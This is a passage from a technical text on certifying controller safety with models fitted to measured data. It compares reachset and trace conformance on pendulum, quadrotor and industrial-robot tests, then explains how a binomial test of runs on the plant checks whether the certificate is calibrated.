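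How a model must account for the measured data depends on the specification. Reachset conformance is enough for plain safety, and requires every measured output to lie in the model's reachable set for that step. Trace conformance requires the model to be able to produce each measured run as a whole, which matters when different runs enter the goal at different steps. On a simulated pendulum, models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen runs as a whole.

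In the tests, the simulated pendulum was 5 per cent longer than the model assumed and a simulated quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, and the disturbance sets were large enough to cover these errors. On data from an industrial robot, trace-conformant models reproduced about 98 per cent of unseen half-second runs, compared with a guaranteed average of 97 per cent. For the quadrotor, coverage was at least 90 per cent in all 50 repetitions of 200 runs. When a variant set some of the runs aside for conformal calibration, its coverage fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions.

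The resulting model has no posterior, so coverage is its only probability, and a verifier has to prove safety for every disturbance in the sets. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions. A new controller changes those conditions because it applies different inputs.

### Runs on the plant and a binomial test

The most direct way to test the certificate's calibration is to draw starting states at random from those certified at 0.9 or more, run the final controller on the plant from each one, and count the failures. This test assumes only that the runs are independent and that later use will resemble them, so it requires no assumptions about the model, the posterior or the noise.

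If the true success rate is 0.9, the probability of five or more failures in 20 runs is about 4 per cent, so that many failures would be good evidence against the certificate. Fewer failures are weak evidence for it, because a system with a true success rate of 0.8 would still fail fewer than five times in 63 per cent of such tests. By the formula used for sampled models, confirming a success rate of at least 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 runs without a failure, and confirming 0.999 takes 2,995.

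This confirms only an average over the certified states, so it can miss a few bad cells among many good ones. Sampling models takes only computing time, but few engineers will run thousands of tests that could crash a real machine, so above some level of reliability the case for a certificate has to rest on the four premises.
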